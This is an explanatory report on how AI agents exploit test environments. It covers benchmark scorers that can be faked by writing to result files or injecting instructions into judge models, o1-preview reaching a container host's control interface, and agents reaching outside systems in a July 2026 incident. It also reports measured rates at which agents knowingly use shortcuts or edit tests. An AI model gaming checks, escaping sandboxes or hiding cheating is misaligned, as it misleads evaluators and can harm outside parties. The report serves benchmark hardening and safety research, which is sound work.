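# How autonomous AI agents exploit weaknesses in test environments and evaluation infrastructure

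## How an AI agent is tested and what the test relies on

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Developers test agents before release, and so do outside evaluators, the firms and institutes that test models they did not build. The tester confines the agent to a computer environment, gives it tasks and scores what it produces. A fixed collection of such tasks is called a benchmark. The scores help people decide where to use a model, and developers also use them to decide which safeguards it needs before public release.

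AI agents have exploited many flaws in test environments. Some flaws let an agent pass a task without doing it. Others let an agent escape the test. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. All of these flaws are in the evaluation infrastructure, which is everything a test relies on: the tasks, the software that runs the agent, the barriers around it, shared services, network rules, the scoring program, the logs and the people who watch them.

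### One run, from instruction to score

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can cope with untidy data. The tester collects ten years of daily rainfall readings from a small weather station and asks the agent to write a program that prints the average rainfall for each calendar month. A run is one attempt by one agent at this task, from the first instruction to the score. Testers usually carry out several runs because the same model behaves differently from one to the next, and the result depends heavily on how they count successes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs. That agent passes all three of three runs only about 42% of the time, but it passes at least one of the three about 98% of the time.

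The run begins with written instructions on where the readings are, what the program should print, and where to save it. The tester assumes that these instructions mention everything the scorer will check, and that a competent person could do the job with the files in the folder. Anthropic describes a failure of the first assumption in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A task could ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place, so an agent that saved it anywhere else failed through no fault of its own.

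The harness connects the model to the task. It sends the model the instruction, carries out the action the model's reply calls for (opening a file, running a program), returns the result, and repeats this until the agent stops or time runs out. The tester relies on the harness to offer tools the model can use. If it doesn't, the score reflects the harness as much as the model. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), which reports on the o1 model's tests and risks, describes such a case. In late 2024, METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, tested an early version of o1. The model seemed weaker than one already on the market when METR used a simple harness, but performed about as well as people who had two hours per task when the harness was adapted. Even then, METR judged about 70% of its failures likely to be spurious, for instance because the model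 had not used the tools correctly.

The agent acts inside a sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep it away from other systems. The sandbox is often a container, a walled-off compartment within a larger machine. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes three axes of isolation: tooling (which tools the agent has, and whether it can execute code), host (whether it can escape into the machine underneath or damage it) and network (what it can contact). For the rainfall task, the agent gets a command line but no browser, cannot access the host, and can contact a single address. The tester relies on these limits holding in practice and on the sandbox starting out clean. In some of Anthropic's internal tests the sandbox was not clean, and Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier runs had left behind.

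The single address belongs to a service that supplies software packages, such as the standard library the agent will want for handling tables. The tester could instead give the agent open internet access. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did so for a set of coding tasks and later found that OpenAI's o3 model had used the connection to look up how other people had already fixed the bug it was supposed to fix. It is more careful to use an internal service that keeps copies of public packages. OpenAI did this before July 2026, according to its technical report on that month's incident. Each run had its own container, which fetched packages from the internal service rather than from public sites, and some workloads could also load web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

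The tester relies on such a service to hand out packages and do nothing else. This is a large assumption because the service must connect both to the outside network, to fetch packages, and to every sandbox it supplies. A fault in the service can therefore give a sandbox a path to the outside network.

When the agent has finished, the scorer runs the rainfall program on readings the agent has never seen and compares the averages with the correct ones. The tester assumes that passing this check is the same as doing the task, but often it is not. In CAISI's example, a tester may want an agent to fix a fault in some software, while the scorer checks only that the software passes a list of tests. Where the scorer runs also matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) runs it outside the sandbox, where it reads a single output folder and recomputes the expected results from hidden data,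 so that an agent cannot simply edit the program that marks its work.

Throughout the run, the harness logs commands, results and any available chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it acts or answers. The log is the tester's main way to find out how the agent got its score, but it helps only if someone reads it. CAISI considers reading every log by hand too slow for long tasks and spot checks too limited to catch rare cheating, so it recommends AI tools that search the logs for suspicious passages. AISI found that models that attempted to cheat in its tests often did not reason about it in their chain of thought and did not reliably report it when asked. Thaman therefore classifies each run from the agent's recorded actions and reports separately whether the output is correct and whether the agent exploited the test, since both can be true of the same run.

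### Three kinds of failure

Suppose somebody forgot to remove the file with the correct averages from the sandbox, and the scorer uses the same readings. The agent can then pass by printing the stored numbers, and the tester learns nothing about its ability to work with data. An agent that does this is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman for CAISI, similarly defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester has built it. This definition does not consider what the model understood. CAISI argues that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement. Whether a model will violate the spirit of an instruction is a separate question that matters for its use outside tests.

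A task is broken when a flaw in it makes a capable agent fail. For example, one year's readings may be missing from the folder, or the scorer may expect averages to one decimal place when the instruction never mentions rounding. A task with no intended solution is impossible, whether the tester built it that way on purpose or by mistake. Anthropic considers a pass rate of zero over many runs to be most often a sign of a broken task rather than a weak agent.

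Such errors can be very large. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at the company then found that the scorer rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. After repairs to the benchmark, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that designers replay a sample of tasks before release to confirm that they can be solved as shipped, and report how often the scorer rejects valid work.

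The remaining kind of failure concerns confinement. If the package service forwards any request to the open internet, the agent can reach systems outside the test. A break-out occurs when an agent gets past a control that should have confined it. If the designers left open some access that they believed was closed, the test is misconfigured, and the agent may have had nothing to get past. In either case, the agent can then take out-of-scope actions, meaning actions its task did not authorise, whether or not it recognises that they are unauthorised. Unlike a wrong score, which misleads those who rely on it, an agent on the open internet can harm people who have nothing to do with the test.

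*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets out two conditions for a rigorous test. An agent should succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested (task validity), and the scorer should report success if and only if the agent has succeeded (outcome validity). The forgotten answer file violates task validity because an agent without the ability can succeed, and the missing readings violate it because an agent with the ability can fail. The unannounced rounding rule violates outcome validity. A test can meet both conditions and still leave the agent a way to reach the internet, so testers need to check confinement separately.

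### Capture-the-flag tests

Many tests of hacking ability use capture-the-flag, a format from competitions for human hackers. The organiser hides a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. Competitors find the string by exploiting the vulnerability or examining the software closely, then submit it as proof of success. The format suits automatic testing well because the scorer only has to compare two strings, and nobody has to judge the quality of an attack. For the system card of o1-preview, an early version of o1 released that September, OpenAI (2024) tested the model on more than a hundred such challenges at high-school, college and professional level. The model had twelve attempts at each challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt.

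A correct flag shows that the agent has the string, but not how the agent got it. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a flag in a configuration file, where someone had included it by accident. Competitors also publish their solutions after a competition, so an agent with internet access can sometimes look up the flag.

Other unexpected solutions are harder to object to. OpenAI noted that most of the solutions found by o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. One challenge was meant to require an advanced programming technique, but a simple one worked. A human contestant who noticed that would deserve the points. The scorer gives the same mark for the simple technique as for the flag in the configuration file, so a tester has to read the log to tell them apart.

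### Why testers switch safeguards off

Publicly released models come with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Developers train them to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity. These safeguards can hide a model's ability in a test, because a model that refuses to attack fails to get the flag, just like one that does not know how. Testers therefore often switch safeguards off to measure the most that a model can do. OpenAI runs such cyber tests without its production classifiers and uses the results to design the safeguards for release. AISI, as a trusted testing partner of the developers, can also disable the classifiers. For o1, OpenAI also tested versions that had not gone through the public model's safety training. It aimed to measure the "worst known case" but still regarded the results as a lower bound, since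 longer runs, different prompts or another harness might reveal more ability.

Testing with the safeguards off makes confinement more important. In a public product, a harmful action may have to get past the model's own training, a classifier and perhaps a user who must approve it. In a cyber test without those safeguards, the agent is told to attack something and given the tools and plenty of time to do it, and little besides the sandbox and the network rules keeps it from reaching outside computers. In its report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI also concludes that it needs strong sandboxing and isolation to run research safely without production safeguards. A tester could leave the classifiers on, but would then be measuring them along with the model. OpenAI (2026) and AISI both point out that a model's behavior in such tests is a poor guide to how its public version behaves.

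### Two early cases

The problem is older than language-model agents. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared, which earned points without finishing the race or bypassing any restriction. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

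The case in the system card of September 2024 involved a version of o1-preview without the safety training for release. OpenAI had set it a capture-the-flag challenge, but a bug kept the container with the vulnerable software from starting, which made the task impossible as designed. The agent searched the test network for the container and found the control interface of the software that ran all the containers on the host machine, which a misconfiguration had left reachable. It briefly tried to repair the challenge, failed, and used the interface to obtain the flag, which counted however the agent obtained it. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from a model, and stressed that its infrastructure had stayed secure because its security did not depend on the barrier between container and host. It also saw elements of power seeking, because the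 model acquired more access when the goal proved impossible and used that access to reach the goal another way. In December OpenAI reported that it had not observed such reward hacking on its cybersecurity tasks with the full o1, but it had changed its test methods in the meantime, so the difference may not be due to the model.

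## Benchmarks that can be passed without doing the task

In both early cases, the agent came across the flaw by itself during a run. BenchJack, an automated audit published in May 2026, looks for such flaws before anyone tests a model. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to ten well-known benchmarks and found a way to score on every one. On most of them, BenchJack reached a near-perfect score without solving a single task.

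### How the audit works

BenchJack directs a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code, in this study) through three stages. The agent first finds where the benchmark's tasks and correct answers are, which code does the scoring, and where a tested model's output enters that code. It then checks the benchmark against a list of eight design errors and notes which tasks each error affects. Finally, it writes and runs an exploit, a program that collects as many points as possible without doing the tasks. The exploit usually replaces the tested model with a stand-in that returns prepared replies.

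Anyone who controls a scoring program can make it print a perfect score, so the exploit has to follow rules. It must start the benchmark in the official way, with either the benchmark's own agent set-up or a minimal one. It may not alter the benchmark beforehand, and it may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

Wang and colleagues chose benchmarks that leading developers use regularly or that are among the newest tests of coding. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro ask an agent to fix reported bugs in real software projects. FrontierSWE sets 17 very long programming tasks, SkillsBench tests coding skills, and MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, OSWorld tests desktop computer use, WebArena tests website use, and NetArena tests computer network management. AgentBench mixes several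 kinds of task. Because these benchmarks were chosen for their prominence, they cannot show what share of all benchmarks have such flaws. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites another audit, ABA, which flagged over a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks.

### Eight design errors

Wang and colleagues based their list on reported cases of reward hacking. An isolation failure occurs when the agent shares an environment with the scorer and can change something the scorer depends on. For example, SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same container as the agent's bug fix, so a file added with the fix could change the reported results. Another error is shipping the answers with the test, either on the agent's disk or at a public address. NetArena's public code repository contained 5,000 of its questions with their answers.

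Some scorers run the agent's text as code inside their own program. AgentBench did this with answers to database questions, so one answer could change how the scorer marked all the later ones. A more general error is to trust output the agent could have produced itself, such as a test log. FrontierSWE, for example, took its final score from a file in a folder the agent could write to.

Other errors concern how the scorer judges an answer. Some benchmarks use a second language model as a judge, and if the judge's prompt doesn't clearly mark off the agent's answer, the judge may follow instructions hidden in it. Weak string matching accepts any answer that contains the right word or number, so an agent can pass by listing many possible answers. Gaps in the evaluation logic let a run pass without a proper check. For example, Terminal-Bench counted a run as passed if no test results came back.

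The last error is giving the agent more access than its task needs, such as administrator rights or an open internet connection. This rarely produces a false score by itself, but it makes the other errors more serious. In AgentBench, code that entered through the scorer could then have taken control of the host machine, because the container had access to the host's container software. OpenAI's o1-preview had found a similar weakness in 2024.

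These categories overlap. Wang and colleagues use the SWE-bench Verified weakness as their example of an isolation failure, but elsewhere they list it as trust in untrusted output.

### From flaw to false score to repair

Suppose the tester in the rainfall example moves the scorer into the agent's sandbox to save time. When the agent finishes, the scorer runs the agent's program, checks the twelve monthly averages and writes "pass" or "fail" to a results file, which the harness then reads. The agent can write to every folder in the sandbox, including the one that holds the results file.

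An agent can pass this benchmark without writing a rainfall program by writing "pass" in the file where the harness looks for the verdict. The scorer is supposed to replace that entry with its own verdict, but it crashes if it cannot find a rainfall program to run. The harness then reads the agent's "pass", and the benchmark credits the agent with the missing analysis.

The tester could delete the results file just before scoring. That stops this trick, but the scorer is still in the sandbox, where the agent can alter it. A better fix is to move the scorer outside. The scorer then runs the agent's program in a fresh sandbox, takes back only the twelve numbers, treats a crash as a failure and stores the verdict where the agent cannot write. The tester should then check that the old trick fails and a legitimate solution passes.

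### What BenchJack found

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so a benchmark's flaw count is a poor measure of how exposed it is. The high totals below come from a few flaws in shared infrastructure, most often isolation failures and trust in untrusted output.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Exploited before patching | Exploited after one round of patches |
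|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 500 (100%) | 400 (80%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 731 (100%) | 171 (23%) |
| FrontierSWE | 17 | 17 (100%) | 17 (100%) |
| MLE-bench | 75 | 74 (99%) | 74 (99%) |
| SkillsBench | 88 | 79 (90%) | 79 (90%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 | 241 (100%) | 228 (95%) |
| OSWorld | 369 | 369 (100%) | 29 (8%) |
| WebArena | 812 | 812 (100%) | 52 (6%) |
| NetArena | 5,030 | 5,000 (99%) | 3,487 (69%) |
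| AgentBench | 903 | 300 (33%) | 135 (15%) |

AgentBench is the exception because it combines several kinds of task with different scorers. The exploit passed all 300 database tasks and none of the others. Wang and colleagues list 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in their overview but report results for 241.

Two of the totals depend on help that a model might not have in a real test. A language model judges some WebArena tasks, and on those tasks BenchJack's stand-in answered for both the agent and the judge, which a model under test could not normally do. The MLE-bench exploit downloaded public competition data and reconstructed the hidden answers from it. MLE-bench leaves the internet connection open, but under BenchJack's own instructions the agent must not download files to cheat.

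### Repeated patching

Wang and colleagues then added a second coding agent to repair the flaws. After each repair, BenchJack searches the benchmark for a new exploit. The cycle ends when it finds none, or when fixing the remaining flaws would require redesigning the benchmark.

The first round of patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Wang and colleagues continued with these four. After three rounds, the share was below 10% on all of them and zero on OSWorld and WebArena. The paper's abstract describes this as a fall from "near 100%", but AgentBench started at 33%. Because these four benchmarks had responded best to the first round, their results probably overstate how well the method works in general.

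Patches worked best when the scorer read results produced where the agent could not alter them. The patched version of SWE-bench Pro blocked network access, kept the agent's workspace separate from the test output and interpreted the results on the host machine. BenchJack could then exploit only tasks from Python projects, and none of the other 465. On Terminal-Bench, the agent kept administrator rights in the container where the tests ran, so it could still tamper with the software that produced the results. Wang and colleagues conclude that code patches cannot fix this kind of design.

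The FrontierSWE result is less certain because the original container images were unavailable and the substitutes lacked most of the task files. Several scoring scripts therefore stopped early and left the agent's false score in place. However, Wang and colleagues also describe a way around the patch for tasks where the script ran as intended.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, that repeating an old exploit is a weak test of a repair. In one SWE-bench Pro task, they blocked the route an agent had used to reach protected material, and the recorded exploit failed. But a readable copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere in the container, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. After they removed the copy, two models made four fresh attempts each. One attempt passed legitimately, and none accessed the protected material.

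A patch can also make a benchmark worse by rejecting honest work. BenchJack's patching cycle has no step that checks for this. One OSWorld patch gives a score of zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the machine the agent controls. That stops an agent from faking the comparison, but it also makes those tasks impossible to pass, even for an honest agent, which may explain some of the improvement on OSWorld.

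*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for repairing benchmark scorers with three agents. One attacks the scorer, another repairs it, and a third tries to solve the task honestly. The method keeps a repair only if the honest attempt passes. On KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics chips, this cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. A repair can still block a legitimate programming method if the honest attempt doesn't use it. This happened on KernelBench, where Zhong and colleagues saved time by using a single known solution instead of the third agent.

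Better isolation seems to help here too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that a similar procedure, which ran the scorer in its own sandbox, cut Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

### The Agent-Eval Checklist

Wang and colleagues turned their eight errors into 30 checks for people who design benchmarks. In plain terms, they are:

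- Isolation (six checks): run the scorer outside the agent's container; keep answers and scoring criteria off the agent's disk; make test files and scoring programs read-only; copy the agent's work out before inspecting it; confirm that nobody has changed the scoring scripts; and, if the agent and scorer must share an environment, use the operating system's permissions to separate them.
- Input handling (four checks): never run the agent's text as code; read structured data with software made for that purpose; if running code is unavoidable, use a restricted interpreter with no access to files; and check that all output has the expected format.
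- Language-model judges (five checks): mark clearly where the agent's text begins and ends; remove or neutralise anything in it that resembles an instruction; make the judge reply in a fixed format; give the judge specific claims or actions to assess instead of the whole record; and compare its verdicts with rule-based checks where possible.
- Scoring (five checks): do not accept partial matches for short answers; try wrong answers on the code that standardises spelling and format; do not quietly leave failed or crashed tasks out of the total; decide how to treat commas, currency symbols and units; and include deliberate attempts at deception in the scorer's own tests.
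- Evaluation logic (three checks): put every type of task through the full scoring process; confirm that the scorer actually uses its checking functions; and run an agent that returns empty answers, since any task that gives it points has a flaw.
- Permissions (five checks): grant only what the task needs, without administrator rights by default; keep the agent away from the controls of the host machine; allow only the internet addresses the task requires, or none; make the host's folders read-only where possible, and never let the agent write outside its own working folder; and review permissions for each task separately.
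- Adversarial testing (two checks): for everything the scorer reads, ask what would happen if the agent controlled it; and attack the whole process, from set-up to score, before release.

The checklist mainly guards against false passes. It has no item for checking that an honest solution succeeds. Such a check would have caught the fault in the CORE-Bench scorer, which rejected correct answers from Opus 4.5. The isolation items matter most at the start of the design because they are the hardest to add later.

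### Whether anyone faked the published scores

BenchJack's results show that scores can be faked, but they are not evidence that published scores were. BenchJack's agent was instructed to find a way to cheat, and it could read the scoring code, which a model in an ordinary test often cannot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show leading models using these exploits in normal runs, and they say that models might find some of them hard to devise.

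Benchmarks seem to be much easier to exploit when agents can read the scoring code. Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to find shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks without letting them see the scorer. The models found shortcuts in 323 tasks (16%), and in 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), which appears to describe the same audit, gives 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). Both rates are far below the 100% that BenchJack reached on Terminal-Bench. Part of the gap may come from the method, since BenchJack looked for a single exploit that would work on every task. But Zhong and colleagues also saw a difference on a single KernelBench task. Agents without the scoring code did not find a particular exploit in 49 attempts, while agents that could read the code used it twice.

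Even these models had been told to cheat. Luo and colleagues instead examined 3,810 passing runs from ordinary tests. On SWE-bench Pro, where BenchJack could fake a pass on every task, the share of compared tasks with confirmed cheating ranged from 0% to 73% depending on the model. BenchJack's percentages therefore can't be used to correct published scores.

At least one published score was inflated. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to Wang and colleagues, it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fixes from the projects' version history.

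## How often agents take a shortcut that a test leaves open

BenchJack's agent cheated because it was instructed to. To find out how often agents cheat without such instructions, researchers build tasks with a known shortcut and count the runs in which the agent uses it. In the rainfall example, the tester would deliberately leave the file of correct averages in the folder without mentioning it, then check each run's log to see whether the agent copied from it.

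### How the experiments work

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) hid shortcuts in data. Each task gives the agent a table with 50 numerical features and a target value in each row, and the agent writes a program to predict the target. It can check its program against a public test set as often as it likes. The researchers then score the final program on rows that the agent never sees and that lack the shortcut.

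In the first of three task families, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the target is

target = β·x + b + noise

where x stands for the features, β for a fixed set of weights, and b for an offset that belongs to the entity and has nothing to do with the features. The features and the offset each account for about 40% of the variation in the target. An honest program can learn only the part that depends on the features. But every entity in the public test set also has four training rows, so a program can look up the entity and average its known targets, which captures the offset too. The held-out rows come from new entities, and there the lookup is useless.

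In the second family, each public test row has four near-copies in the training data with the same target, so a program can copy the target from them. In the third, the target is a coin flip, so a program can beat 50% only by luck or by fitting the public test rows.

Seven agents attempted these tasks at three data sizes and with two prompts, which gave 1,258 judged runs. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged each run from its code, its actions and its scores on both test sets. They were told which shortcut the task contained, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. Both belong to model families under test, but a judge from another family, GLM-5.2, gave a similar overall rate. Agreement with people was lower, as each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases. These cases had a clear human label and came from a sample weighted towards difficult ones.

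In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, the shortcuts are in the agent's working environment. Thaman tested 13 models on four kinds of work: processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding datasets from fragments. Each model attempted 40 separate task instances and 35 chains, in which later tasks depend on earlier results. In one task, the agent must find identifiers in a large log, but a nearby file that the instructions don't mention already lists them. OpenAI's o3 copied the list in two tool calls, while searching the log takes about eight. Fixed rules flag exploits in the logs of the agents' runs. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three wrong flags and no missed exploits.

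*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. It takes 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and changes the tests to contradict the written task. Each task has two versions, one with a single wrong expected value and one with two tests that require different results from the same input. The prompt forbids changing the tests, and its strictest form includes an instruction to stop and report any flawed test. A pass therefore means that the agent departed from the written task or edited the tests, so no judge is needed. The study tested eight models and allowed up to ten submissions per run.

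AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers five models in ordinary capture-the-flag tests with no planted shortcuts. The rules of these tests limited what the agent was allowed to do. A language model read the logs and flagged attempts to break the rules, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the machine that hosted the test. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some attempts.

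### What the rates measure

The figures below come from AISI's chart, as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Experiment | What counts | Rates |
|---|---|---|
| BaitBench (Prasad and colleagues) | The final program relies on the shortcut or shows the expected gap on held-out rows | 57.1% overall; from 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) to 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
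| Reward Hacking Benchmark (Thaman) | The log shows an exploit, whether or not the answer is correct | From 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| ImpossibleBench, SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests (Zhong and colleagues) | The agent passes | 38% on average; GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, o3 49% |
| Cyber tests (AISI) | The agent attempts something outside the rules, successfully or not | From 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4, 67 of 475 runs) |

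Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they measure different things under different conditions. GPT-5.4's rate was 50.0% in BaitBench and 14.1% in AISI's tests. OpenAI's o3 used an exploit in 11.8% of cases in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, where it could do the work honestly, but it passed 49% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, which were impossible to pass honestly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking on 30 programming tasks as the difference between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests, instead of counting runs.

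Even within one experiment, the overall rate depends on the choice of tasks. In BaitBench, the judges found reward hacking in 82.5% of runs with shared entities and 72.5% with near-copies, but only 16.3% with coin-flip targets. Without the coin-flip tasks, the overall rate would be 77.5%. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. Kimi K2.5's BaitBench rate was low partly because 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments. In the other 79 runs, its rate was 46.8%.

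BaitBench also defines reward hacking broadly, so its judges could apply the label to a program that reached the expected gap through ordinary optimisation, with no sign that the agent knew. The standard prompt forbade the agent to use the public test answers directly, but it did not forbid looking up an entity. In real work, that can be good practice. For example, a shop that wants to predict what its existing customers will buy should use their past purchases. The result under the second prompt is more worrying, because the rate was still 54.0% even though that prompt explicitly ruled out gains from shared entities and duplicates.

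### Whether the agents knew

Prasad and colleagues conclude that agents "frequently submitted exploits they recognized as invalid". Their evidence is what the agents wrote during their runs. A further language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read this text for the 681 runs that both judges had labelled reward hacking, and sorted the runs by the awareness they showed:

- In 113 runs (16.6%), the agent questioned whether its method was valid.
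- In 291 runs (42.7%), it identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy.
- In 225 runs (33.0%), it discussed only general concerns, such as whether the program would work on new data.
- In the other 52 runs, it showed no awareness or left no usable text.

About one run in six therefore directly supports the conclusion. Agents named the shortcut or questioned the method in 59.3% of these runs, but most of those agents seem to have regarded the shortcut as sound modelling. The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the method in 34.7% of its reward-hacking runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.1%.

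Thaman found that models with a visible chain of thought gave an explicit reason there for 72% of their exploits, usually that the exploit was quicker or more practical. When asked, models that had attempted to cheat in AISI's tests described the attempt as wrong less than half the time. Some had considered beforehand whether an action would be cheating and then taken it anyway.

A model may still be aware that it is cheating when its reasoning doesn't mention it. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning text for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model determines when to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases.

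### The effect of instructions

BaitBench's second prompt told agents not to keep any improvement that seemed to depend on leaked data, duplicates or similar shortcuts, and to report such cases. This lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 percentage points, although that could be chance.

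The warning had a clearer effect on what agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs in which the agent used the shortcut under both prompts. The share of agents that questioned the method rose from 9.7% without the warning to 26.5% with it, but those agents still submitted it. In a smaller trial, the researchers asked agents to label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the rate of shortcut use was 56.3% with the labels and 55.6% without.

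Instructions made much more difference in ImpossibleBench. On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under the loosest wording to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt included instructions to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so a pass under that prompt is weak evidence of disobedience. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording had less effect, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

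Agents seem to take fewer shortcuts when they have an acceptable way to finish without passing the tests. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by asking for human intervention, GPT-5's shortcut rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. BaitBench had no such option. Its instructions were to keep looking for improvements until someone interrupted, which may be one reason its warning had so little effect.

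Prohibiting exploits also has a limited effect during training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports on four models trained to code by reinforcement learning, using prompts that described three possible exploits. Forbidding them in the prompt delayed and reduced reward hacking, but all four models still learned it.

### Difficulty, training and access

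Agents in the Reward Hacking Benchmark cheated more when honest work took longer. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, for example with more data or tighter time limits, but left the same shortcuts in place. The typical honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23. o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the rates for the two Claude 4.5 models rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%. No model's rate fell, though the rise for either Claude model could be due to chance.

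Exploit rates also rose sharply in chains of five tasks. Thaman attributes this to the fifth step being the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the exact length at which rates rise is uncertain.

ImpossibleBench shows the opposite pattern, with agents cheating more on tasks that were easier in their original form. The two results are compatible if agents cheat more when the shortcut saves more effort. An agent has to understand a complicated program before it can cheat on a test of it, whereas copying a list from a file takes the same effort however large the log is. BaitBench partly fits this explanation. The overall shortcut rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because more data makes honest prediction easier. However, the rate did not fall in this way on the tasks with shared entities.

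Training also seems to matter. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training data, but V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Thaman found exploits in 0.6% of V3's results and 13.9% of R1-Zero's. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the whole later stage of training differed. Thaman also reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in all four task families, which is puzzling because ten instances of a six-step family are too few to produce a rate between zero and 1%.

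In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the program or model that awards the reward) favoured one coding style and the user or developer favoured another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. They then checked whose preference each copy followed. They repeated this with successive versions of o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and later versions followed the grader's preference more often. Following the grader's preference is not the same as reward hacking, because a model can learn to skip difficult tests without also learning what the grader favours.

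More capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating among its five models. It thinks training methods explain much of the variation, although it did not test this directly.

Changes to the test environment greatly reduced how often agents took shortcuts. Thaman restricted file access, varied intermediate results between runs, checked each step and protected the scorer more strictly. Together, these changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made agents worse at the original tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests reduced their performance less and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could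 still write programs that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

### From planted shortcuts to ordinary tests

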